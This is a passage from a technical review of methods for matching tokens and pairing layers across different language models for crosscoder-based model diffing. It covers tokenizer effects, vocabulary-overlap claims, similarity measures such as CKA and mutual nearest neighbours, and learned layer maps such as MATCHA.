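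Token matching can lose activations on numbers even in English text. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Qwen3's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3.2's splits them into groups of up to three. A ten-digit phone number is ten tokens for Qwen3 and as few as four for Llama, so matching can leave six of Qwen3's ten activations unused.

Whitespace causes problems when matching tokens in code. Some tokenizers give every space its own token, some merge a run of spaces into one token, and a few collapse all whitespace to a single space. Indentation determines the structure of a Python program, but the matching algorithms skip pure whitespace, so activations at indentation tokens never enter the dataset. Three of Jiralerspong and Bricken's eight Llama–Qwen failures also contained code. Ognev and colleagues' 91% to 93% coverage comes from English prose and may not hold for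 source code.

### Distortions that survive a correct match

The number of unused activations inside windows has been measured, but the effect of leaving them out has only been inferred. The unused activations aren't a random sample, because they come from the beginnings and middles of long words, rare names and numbers. A latent that is active only at the first token of a surname could therefore be nearly absent from the data.

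At the same layer, two models may be at different stages of processing a word if one reads it whole and the other reads it in pieces. A model that reads "unbelievable" as one token has the entire word before its first layer, while a model that reads "unbel", "iev" and "able" needs some layers to combine them.

There is some evidence that this happens. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a comparison of mT5 and ByT5, two models with the same architecture and training data, in which ByT5 needed more layers to encode the structure of words. ByT5 is an extreme case, though, because it reads single bytes. Results from Ognev and colleagues provide an indirect check on more typical models. Each of their four models independently picks 128 latents from the shared dictionary at every aligned position, and on average all four agree on 59. For rare content words, which tokenizers split more often, they still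 agree on about 90% as many. So the effect looks small at the depth they used, about 85% of the way through each model. It may well be larger in early layers, and grouping positions by window length would test for it more directly than grouping them by word frequency.

The correct next token can also differ between models even when the upcoming text is the same. After "The wall fell in", model A from the first example predicts "1989" and model B predicts "198". This should matter most in late layers, since the model computes its predictions from the last one. Ognev and colleagues found that decoding one model's latents into another model's space explained 65% of the variance at mid depth and 60% at 85% depth. The drop is consistent with diverging predictions making the activations less similar, but other things change with depth too, so the cause is inferred.

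The start of a text is a special case because Llama's tokenizer puts a start token before every text and Qwen's doesn't. Transformers often produce an outsized activation at the first position. In Llama that position holds the start token, which the matching algorithm skips, but in Qwen it holds a real word. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, and excluded any activation more than twice the batch's median length from the loss. The link between these outliers and the missing start token is an inference.

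The effects of chat templates are also inferred. A chat template is the markers and fixed text that a model's developer wraps around each message, and it can include ordinary words, such as a line with the current date. If that line appears on only one side, the decoded strings differ from the start, and growing windows may never close. Over 99% of Jiralerspong and Bricken's samples aligned, so their chats probably had no text like this on only one side.

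Leaving templates out avoids this problem, but a chat model then receives conversations in a format it wasn't trained to answer. Behaviour that depends on the format, such as refusing a request, may show up less clearly in the activations. To measure this effect, one could run the same model on the same chats with and without its template and compare the activations at the same words.

### Does vocabulary overlap decide which models align?

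Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, argue that tokenizer compatibility largely determines whether a linear map can connect two models. Without finetuning either model, they fit a map from one model's final activations to the other's. They then pass the mapped activations to the second model's output head, the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every possible next token.

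They fitted each map on 4,000 training examples and had the hybrid answer 100 new instructions. Two language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The larger unmodified models scored about 6.5 to 7. For vocabularies $V_A$ and $V_B$, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{|V_A \cup V_B|}$$

Across 23 pairs of larger models, $J$ had a correlation of 0.82 with the score, though some pairs didn't fit the pattern.

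| Source → target | Vocabulary overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 0.643 | 4.47 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 0.643 | 3.90 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.316 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 0.316 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Apertus-8B | 0.316 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-27B | 0.063 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Gemma-3-27B | 0.057 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.061 | 1.13 |
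| Gemma-3-270M → Gemma-3-27B | 1.000 | 1.06 |

The Mistral-Nemo rows are hard to reconcile with the claim, because mapping works in only one direction even though the overlap is the same in both. Apertus-8B adds to the difficulty. Its vocabulary is almost identical to Mistral-Nemo's (an overlap of 0.999), yet a Qwen2.5 model maps well into Apertus-8B while a larger Qwen2.5 model maps badly into Mistral-Nemo. Something other than the tokenizer must be responsible for these differences.

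Gorbett and Jana put more weight on a second measure, the share of positions at which both tokenizers produce the same token. It correlates at 0.90 with the score, and they report values of at least 0.67 for good pairs and at most 0.24 for failures. But Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo fails despite a value of 0.672. The measure also compares tokens by index, so one extra split early in a text can make every later token count as a mismatch.

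The evidence on Gemma is weaker than it looks. In every failed pair with a large Gemma model, Gemma is the target. The only maps from one Gemma model to another start from the 270M model, which fails with every target, probably because it is too small. A map from Gemma-3-12B to Gemma-3-27B would be a much better test because the two models share a tokenizer, so if that map failed too, the tokenizer couldn't be the reason.

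Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice results also count against the claim. They tested some model pairs on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the output head of Gemma-3-270M. Llama-3-8B dropped from 58% to 49%. Gemma alone scored 22%, about what guessing would give. So even with a vocabulary overlap of about 0.06, a linear map into Gemma's space can carry the information needed to choose the right letter, although it fails when the task is to write a longer answer.

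The figure of 0.06 may be misleading because tokenizers mark the space before a word in different ways. Altıntaş and colleagues had to reconcile these markers before they could compare vocabularies. Gemma and Mistral-7B use the marker from the SentencePiece tokenizer library, while Llama 3 and Qwen use another. If Gorbett and Jana compared the entries as raw strings, they would have counted " the" and every other word with a space before it as different tokens in the two groups. The real difference is probably small for English, since most of Ognev and colleagues' windows closed on a single token in every model, including Gemma 3.

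The alignment also worked for Gemma. After rescaling, the other three models' latents explained about 78% of the variance in Gemma's activations, more than for any other target. A plain linear map from Gemma to Qwen3 and back, through Qwen3's part of the shared dictionary, kept 69% of the reconstruction quality of Gemma's own sparse autoencoder. The same procedure kept 67% for Qwen3.5, which is from the same family as Qwen3 but has a different attention design. Low vocabulary overlap evidently doesn't prevent a useful linear map.

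Activation size is an obvious possible cause, because Gemma's activations differ in scale from the other models' by up to three orders of magnitude. This difference can break some methods. An ordinary crosscoder that Ognev and colleagues trained on the same aligned positions explained only 23% of Gemma's variance, compared with 68% to 69% for the other three models.

Differences in activation length are a less likely explanation for Gorbett and Jana's failures. They take activations after the final normalization step, which removes most of these differences, and a least-squares map can absorb any constant rescaling. Another possible explanation, though only a guess, is that spaces are lost. Each token produced by the target's head has to go back to the source model as text, and if SentencePiece's space marker is dropped, the words run together. That would garble a paragraph but leave a one-letter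 answer intact, which fits the results for Gemma. It wouldn't explain the results for Mistral-Nemo.

Their claim also applies only to the end of the network. When they repeated the test at different depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, accuracy on MMLU was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and 70% and 58% at the last layer. They conclude that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers. But they seem to send the mapped activation directly to the target's output head, which isn't trained to decode middle-layer activations even from its own model. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers don't correspond, and Ognev and colleagues' better results at mid depth suggest that they often do.

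Altıntaş and colleagues built 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, training data and starting weights, but different tokenizers. So far they have compared the models' answers but not their activations. Fitting linear maps between the models' activations would be a controlled test of how much of the difficulty in matching them comes from the tokenizer alone.

Their behavioural results matter for model diffing because they show that a tokenizer can cause real differences between models. When questions contained decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, 13 of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such characters to plain ones before splitting the text, lost only 11%. A crosscoder could pair the activations on such text perfectly and still find a large difference that comes from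 the tokenizers rather than from what the two models learned from their training data.

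## Do layers at the same relative depth do the same work?

Matching tokens fixes the position in the text, but each model still has dozens of activations there, one per layer. The simplest way to pair layers is by relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the model's number of layers. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model is then paired with layer 18 of a 36-layer model. This only makes sense if different models do similar things at similar relative depths. To check that, researchers need a way to compare layers whose vectors have different dimensions.

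### Measuring similarity across widths

The researcher runs the same $n$ texts through both models and takes one activation per text from each. Two common measures then compare how the texts lie relative to one another in the two spaces, which avoids comparing A's vectors with B's directly.

Mutual nearest neighbours looks only at which texts are close together. Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ texts whose activations in A are closest to that of text $i$, and $N_B(i)$ the same for B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

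$$m_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)\right|$$

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) uses the whole arrangement. Stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $Z_A$ with $d_A$ columns and $Z_B$ with $d_B$, and subtract each column's mean. Write $M_{AB}$ for the product $Z_A^\top Z_B$, and define $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$ in the same way. The norm $\|M\|_F$ of a matrix is what one gets by squaring all its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The formula, which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) also gives, is then

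$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|M_{AB}\|_F^2}{\|M_{AA}\|_F\,\|M_{BB}\|_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either space, or multiplying all of its vectors by a constant, leaves it unchanged.

Here are four texts in a model of width 1 and a model of width 2.

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (3, 4) |
| 2 | 2 | (−3, 4) |
| 3 | −2 | (3, −4) |
| 4 | −3 | (−3, −4) |

In both models, texts 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are texts 3 and 4, so $m_1 = 1$. For CKA, $Z_A^\top Z_B = (6, 40)$, whose squared entries add up to 1,636. Dividing this by the product of the two norms, 26 and about 73.4, gives a CKA of 0.86. It is below 1 because the relative distances differ between the models. In A, text 1 is five times as far from text 3 as from text 2, but in B it is only a third further from text 3 than from text 2.

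Swapping B's vectors for texts 2 and 3 changes every nearest neighbour and lowers $m_1$ to 0, but it lowers CKA only to 0.50. The average CKA over all possible orderings of B's rows is 0.45, so a value of 0.50 is not good evidence of even moderate similarity.

Chance levels matter with real models too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that, for $n$ texts and $k$ neighbours, the chance level of mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the models' widths, while the chance level of CKA grows with width relative to the number of texts. With 2,048 texts and $k = 10$, chance for mutual nearest neighbours is about 0.005. For random vectors of width $d = 4{,}096$ and the same number of texts, CKA would be roughly $d/(n+d) = 0.67$. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but a raw CKA of 0.6 on a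 small sample could still be very weak evidence of similarity.

Their remedy is to shuffle B's rows a few hundred times and record the score each time. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Someone who searches all 32 × 36 = 1,152 layer pairs and reports the highest score also has to take the highest of the 1,152 scores in each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is well above a typical one. When Gröger and colleagues did this for language and vision models, most of the apparent rise in CKA with model capability disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the CKA result, arguing that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend. Both sides agree that models share neighbours, so shared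 neighbours are the safer measure for comparing layers of different widths.

### A diagonal band

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) applied mutual nearest neighbours to 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, through each model. They kept the activation at the last token of each text, which avoids having to match tokens, and set $k$ to 10. They scored every layer of each model against every layer of every other model.

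The high scores form a diagonal band when plotted as a grid. Activations have similar nearest neighbours in layers at similar relative depths, even across models, and different ones in layers far apart in depth, even within one model. Wolfram and Schein conclude that models go through much the same progression of geometries, stretched or squeezed to fit their number of layers.

One of their examples is an advertisement for ice-climbing training. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6, yet layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none in common. The later pair is well matched in relative depth, at 94% of the way through Llama and 95% of the way through Gemma's 42 layers, but the earlier pair is at 31% and 48%. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

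The paper's statistical test also can't distinguish matching by relative depth from matching by layer index. It compares average scores inside and outside a band that pairs layer $j$ of the shallower model with layers $j$ to $j + (L_1 - L_2)$ of the deeper one, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the layer counts of the deeper and shallower models. For every pair of models, the average score was higher inside the band, and the differences were significant even after allowing for the similarity between neighbouring layers. But the band includes both the layer with the same index and the one at the same relative depth, and for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B it is 11 layers wide. The best match for each layer is better evidence for relative depth, because it stayed fairly close to the proportional line in all the pairs.

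The diagonal band also depends on the text. On strings of 100 random characters, the models still shared many neighbours, but the band disappeared. Both early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters, so an early layer of one model could match a late layer of another. Comparing layers on unusual inputs may therefore show no correspondence, or a misleading one.

### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

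A different kind of test led to a similar conclusion. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The models have 28 and 48 layers, which makes 1,344 maps. For each one they measured the relative error

$$\frac{\left\|h_\ell^{14B} - f_{\ell m}\!\left(h_m^{1.5B}\right)\right\|}{\left\|h_\ell^{14B}\right\|}$$

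where $f_{\ell m}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $\ell$ of the large one. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Instead, the lowest errors lay along a diagonal, with layers at the same relative position mapping best to each other. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the pattern was clear.

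This test is stricter than counting shared neighbours, because a linear map has to recover the actual vectors. But it covers a much easier case, since the two models share a tokenizer, a developer and probably most of their training data. Llama and Qwen have less in common, as do GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that in five models with 16 to 32 layers, the best layer for reading off whether an answer is correct was between 56% and 70% of the way through the model. This is some evidence that relative depth is a rough guide, at least for this kind of information. In a 36-layer model, that range would span about layers 20 to 25, which is too wide to identify a single layer.

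### Why a deeper model might stretch the same computation

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) offers a reason for the stretching. To explain why a sentence and its translation have similar activations in a model's middle layers, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every sentence is generated from a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for $L$ levels, until the bottom row is the text. Two languages can share the upper levels, which stand for meaning, and differ in the lower ones, which stand for vocabulary and grammar.

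The best way to predict the next token in such data is known. The predictor first works up from the visible tokens, inferring the hidden symbols level by level, which takes $L - 1$ steps. It then works down the tree to the next token in another $L$ steps, so a tree with four levels takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network with one step per layer, and found that linear maps could predict its layers from those of a trained eight-layer transformer in roughly the expected order. Translations are most alike in the middle layers because the network represents the shared upper levels of the tree there.

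The number of steps depends on the data, not the network. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on the same data and found that, in those with at least seven layers, similarity rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern, stretched to fit the network's depth. Matching layers by relative depth would then be right if the pattern stretches evenly. It did so roughly in their toy models with 16-token sentences, but the theory doesn't require it.

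The same work describes a case where the rule would fail. If all sentences have the same tree shape, a network can make the whole descent in the last layer rather than gradually, and similarity then peaks just before the end instead of in the middle. The solution the transformers learned depended on the amount of training data and on how often sentences mixed the two languages. Two networks with equal depth could therefore reach the same stage at different layers. Doshi and colleagues expect networks trained on natural language to tend towards the gradual descent, because real sentences vary in structure.

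Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, that many middle layers do roughly the same job, each with some error, and that adding layers helps by averaging out the errors. They measured how far each layer of the Pythia models turns the residual-stream vector. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, however deep the model was. The middle layers turned it much less, by an angle that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. These smaller turns are consistent with stretching, but successive middle layers pushed the vector in nearly unrelated directions, which one would not expect from small steps along a single smooth path.

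If that is right, the exact choice of middle layer matters less than the stretching account implies, since adjacent layers do much the same thing. The layers can't all be interchangeable, because Wolfram and Schein found that an activation's nearest neighbours change steadily with depth. But the alternative account allows for several groups of layers with different functions, each containing more layers in deeper models, which would also produce a diagonal. It also suggests that stretching doesn't apply at the ends. If the first layer does the same job in every model, it should match the first layer of any other model.

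### Where relative depth goes wrong

Wolfram and Schein saw something like this exception when they compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers matched almost one to one, while in the middle many Llama layers matched a few Mistral layers. Relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 10 with Llama's layer 25, but a one-to-one match would pair it with layer 10. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about 15 to 20 layers to parse its input, and that a smaller model can shorten the more abstract processing that follows. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the best matches are never far from proportional depth. At the least, matching by relative depth is less reliable when the models differ greatly in size.

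*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found similar bending in learned layer maps, which curve away from the proportional line in the middle when the two models differ in depth. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) found that a single layer of a shallow network often corresponds to several neighbouring layers of a deeper one.

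The best match for a late layer is poorly defined. Wolfram and Schein found that the late layers are all fairly similar to one another, so several candidates can score almost equally well. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely affected the model's computations at later tokens, and that its provisional prediction started to converge on the final one at about the halfway point. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. This may explain why the late layers are so similar, since small refinements would leave a text's neighbours largely unchanged from one layer to the next.

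It's also unclear whether models agree equally well at every depth. Wolfram and Schein found about as much similarity in the middle as at the ends. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports a dip, with correlations between the models' distances of 0.33 to 0.45 in mid-network and about 0.65 at the last layer. The results may differ partly because of the measure, since models can agree on neighbours while disagreeing on distances. But *Five Architectures* also compared layers at the same relative depth, whereas Wolfram and Schein chose the most similar layer. If the best match for a middle layer is a few layers away from the one at the same relative depth, comparing by relative depth would produce a dip even if the models agree there.

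The tokenizer can move the stages too. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026, *Alignment without Transfer*) trained 39 models with one billion parameters and 16 layers each, varying only the languages and the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 entries, spread over 419, 20, five or two languages. With fewer languages, German had more entries and its words broke into fewer pieces.

For each layer they measured the share of sentences whose true translation was the closest match in both directions. This is the first layer at which English and German reached 90%:

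| Languages sharing the vocabulary | First layer at 90% |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

That shift is three layers out of 16, almost a fifth of the model's depth, with no change in the architecture. Correct answers to factual questions also became readable at earlier layers with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. A likely explanation is that a model needs extra layers to put a word back together from many pieces, as in the comparison of mT5 and ByT5.

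Better tokenizers also made better models, but about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained after von Rad and colleagues controlled for model quality. The trend had exceptions, such as a slight fall in alignment for Chinese between the five-language and two-language tokenizers. They trained only one model per setting, and they compared two languages inside one model rather than two models on one text. The results therefore bear only indirectly on layer matching, but they suggest a problem. If Qwen's vocabulary covers Chinese better than Llama's does, Qwen may reach a given stage earlier on Chinese text but not on English text, in which case no single pair of layers would be right for both languages.

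### Does similar geometry mean similar function?

These comparisons measure where activations lie, not what the model does with them, and either can change without the other. In a network that computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$, with hidden activations $W_1 x$, replacing $W_1$ with $G W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 G^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $G$ leaves every output the same, but can change the distances between hidden activations almost arbitrarily. Changing only $W_2$ gives different outputs from identical hidden activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks of this kind and confirm that neither similar activations nor similar outputs guarantee the other. They also find that networks whose outputs withstand noise in the weights have much less freedom, and must use representations specific to the task. If trained language models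 are robust in this sense, similar geometry is some evidence of similar function.

Surface features can also produce agreement. Many of the texts that Llama and Gemma placed near the ice-climbing advertisement ended with a line about following someone on Twitter. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that scrambled sentences align across models nearly as well as intact ones at the first layer, but less well in later layers. High similarity in early layers may therefore reflect little more than the words themselves.

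Two sets of activations can have similar geometry but use different directions. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a shared hidden symbol from activations in one of their artificial languages, then applied it to activations from the other. If the model's training data contained no sentences mixing the two languages, the probe failed, even though the geometry had become similar. Separately trained models normally differ in this way, so a researcher still needs a feature map after finding layers that match well.

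The residual stream is a running sum, so two layers can also have similar activations because of what earlier layers added, even if they add quite different things themselves. Doshi and colleagues subtract from each layer's activation whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer's activation, which leaves roughly the new information. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this made the activations of translated sentences more similar at most layers. Comparing layers across models this way would test more directly whether they do the same work.

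Similar geometry may be enough for training a crosscoder, because its shared latents only need both activations to contain the same concepts. Testing the stronger claim, that one layer could replace the other, requires an intervention such as model stitching. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tried this with models from the same family, mostly at their middle layers. Feeding the smaller model's activations through a linear map into the larger model did not recover the larger model's full performance.

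## How should one choose which layers to pair?

Researchers have used at least six rules for pairing layers, and for the same two models, different rules can choose layers that are far apart. The source model supplies activations, and the target model is the one whose activations they should match. The models have $L_s$ and $L_t$ layers, respectively. Each rule gives the source layer, or mixture of source layers, to pair with target layer $\ell_t$.

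### Relative depth and terminal alignment

Command-V (2026), a method for transferring finetuned behaviour between models, pairs layers by relative depth and rounds down:

$$\ell_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s\,\ell_t}{L_t} \right\rfloor$$

If the source is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and the target is GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24, then layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B pairs with layer 36 × 12 / 24 = 18 of the DeepSeek model.

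Terminal alignment counts back from the output instead. The last layers form a pair, then the second-to-last layers, and so on until the shallower model runs out of layers:

$$\ell_s = \ell_t + (L_s - L_t)$$

Fu and colleagues use this rule to decide which layers' caches to combine. The rule pairs layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 24 of the DeepSeek model, whereas matching by relative depth would pair layer 12 with layer 18.

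| GPT-OSS-20B layer | DeepSeek layer by relative depth | DeepSeek layer by terminal alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 18 | 27 | 30 |
| 24 | 36 | 36 |

The rules agree at the last layer and differ more towards the first. Terminal alignment makes sense near the output, where every model produces next-token predictions, but it's hard to justify pairing one model's first layer with the other's thirteenth. If the deeper model is the target, its first 12 layers have no partner. Fu and colleagues can accept this because the receiving model keeps its own cache at every layer.

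A smaller problem with relative depth is that rounding makes the pairing depend slightly on which model is the source. The rule maps layer 11 of GPT-OSS-20B to layer 16 of the DeepSeek model (16.5, rounded down), but it maps layer 16 of the DeepSeek model to layer 10 of GPT-OSS-20B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model, which follows neither rule exactly. They describe both as middle layers. Layer 12 is halfway through its model, while layer 16 is 44% of the way through, two layers before halfway. The difference probably matters little, since neighbouring middle layers have similar activations. But if both models add some concept to the residual stream at around the halfway point, the GPT-OSS-20B activations could include it while the DeepSeek activations come from just before it is added. A crosscoder might then learn a latent for the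 concept that is exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B. Training a second crosscoder with layer 18 of the DeepSeek model would show whether any of the exclusive latents depend on this choice.

### Weights from measured similarity

Both rules use only the number of layers. A researcher can instead measure how similar the layers are, for example by computing the CKA score $c_{\ell j}$ between each target layer $\ell$ and each source layer $j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

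$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{e^{c_{\ell j}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L_s} e^{c_{\ell k}}}$$

The source's side of the pair is then a weighted average of its activations at all layers, $\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j$.

When a softmax converts CKA scores into layer weights, no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another, because CKA lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one of 36 source layers has a CKA of 0.9 with the target layer and the other 35 have 0.4. The best layer gets a weight of 4.5% and each of the others gets 2.7%, so the result is close to a plain average over the whole network. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.05 before the softmax raises the best layer's weight to 99.8%. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* tested CKA weights as a baseline and lists no temperature setting for them. Its poor results for CKA may therefore come from near-uniform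 averaging, and they are weak evidence about picking only the layer with the highest CKA.

Optimal transport takes a different approach. The mathematics comes from the problem of shipping goods from warehouses to customers at the lowest total cost. The hierarchical version, which Shah and Khosla use in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2026), solves this problem at two levels. For target layer $\ell$ and source layer $j$, it first finds the cheapest way to match their neurons, where $c(a,b)$ is the cost of matching neuron $a$ with neuron $b$ (one minus their correlation, for instance):

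$$C_{\ell j} = \min_{Q} \sum_{a,b} Q_{ab}\, c(a,b)$$

It then uses these totals as the costs of matching whole layers:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{\ell,j} P_{\ell j}\, C_{\ell j}$$

In the standard form, every row of $P$ must add up to $1/L_t$ and every column to $1/L_s$, so each model uses all of its layers equally. This prevents one source layer from being matched to every target layer. But if the optimal plan keeps the layers in order, the equal shares force it to match layers by relative depth. Layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B would get a third of its weight from layer 17 of the DeepSeek model and two thirds from layer 18, regardless of their activations. This would be wrong if some stage of processing took up a larger share of the layers in one model than in the other.

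### Several layers at fixed offsets

Yun and colleagues start from relative depth but take three source layers instead of one. Their version of the rule always pairs first layers with first layers and last with last:

$$\pi(\ell_t) = 1 + \operatorname{round}\left((\ell_t - 1)\,\frac{L_s - 1}{L_t - 1}\right)$$

They then use layers $\pi - 4$, $\pi$ and $\pi + 4$. If a number falls outside the model's range, they use the first or last layer instead. For layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, this gives layers 14, 18 and 22 of the DeepSeek model. They join the three vectors end to end rather than averaging them. This lets the feature map treat each layer differently, but it triples the number of inputs.

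On 100 held-out prompts, three layers of Ministral-3-14B predicted the attention keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B better than one layer did. A layer's keys and values contain only the part of the residual stream that its attention reads, so a second layer's can supply information that the first layer's lack. The gain may be smaller for the residual stream itself, which already contains what the earlier layers added.

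Yun and colleagues also tested a baseline called KV Ridge. For each target layer, it measures how well every source layer predicts the target's values on sample data and keeps the best eight. This method also works for choosing a single layer, and it needs no assumption about depth.

### Learning the layer map from prompts

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* introduces MATCHA, which learns the weights instead of fixing them in advance. It runs a prompt through both models and records the last token's activation after every layer. Stacking these activations gives a matrix $X_s$ with $L_s$ rows for the source model and a matrix $X_t$ with $L_t$ rows for the target. The aim is to predict $X_t$ from $X_s$.

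Attention in a transformer decides how much each earlier token matters by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector. MATCHA makes the same comparison between layers:

1. Each target layer has a query, a vector of length $d$ that MATCHA learns in training and then uses for every prompt. It can't depend on the target's activations, because those are what the method has to predict. The queries form the rows of a matrix $Q$.
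2. Each source layer gets a key, which is its activation multiplied by a learned matrix $W_K$. The keys therefore change with the prompt.
3. A softmax over the source layers turns the query–key products into weights:

$$\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,(X_s W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

4. The weights mix the source's layers, and a feature map carries the result into the target's space:

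$$Z = \alpha X_s W, \qquad \hat{X}_t = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix and FF is a small two-layer network, and all layers share both. The weight matrix $\alpha$ has a row for each target layer and a column for each source layer, and each row sums to 1. If a target layer's scaled products with source layers 18, 17 and 16 were 2, 1 and 0, and all other source layers scored far lower, the weights on those three layers would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

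MATCHA first rescales each layer by its own mean and standard deviation, so that layers with large activations don't dominate the loss. Training then minimizes the mean squared difference between $\hat{X}_t$ and $X_t$. Relative depth and terminal alignment are special cases in which each row puts nearly all of its weight on one source layer. MATCHA could therefore have learned either, but it usually spread the weight over a band of neighbouring layers.

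### What learning the map gains

The researchers tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. The data came from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, with 1,030 conversations for training and validation and 300 prompts for testing. For each test prompt, they mapped the source model's activations into the target's activation space and checked whether the nearest of the target's real activations came from the same prompt. Recall is the share of test prompts for which it did.

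| Method | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper to shallower (18) | Shallower to deeper (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Terminal alignment | 0.716 | 0.759 | – |
| CKA weights | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

The paper labels these groups by size (comparable, larger to smaller, smaller to larger) but sorts the models by depth, so Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as larger than Llama-3.1-8B, with 32. The models in the "comparable" group all have 28 layers but range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

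MATCHA's lead over relative depth is 0.106 between models of equal depth and 0.122 from shallower to deeper models. When both models have 28 layers, relative depth and terminal alignment are the same rule, yet they scored 0.727 and 0.716. Differences of about 0.01 can therefore come from training settings alone, but MATCHA's lead is about ten times as large.

Neither fixed rule was consistently better. With Gemma-2-2B as the target and Qwen2.5-3B as the source, terminal alignment had a recall of 0.701, compared with 0.556 for relative depth. When the source was Llama-3.1-8B instead, relative depth had the higher recall, at 0.834 compared with 0.791 for terminal alignment.

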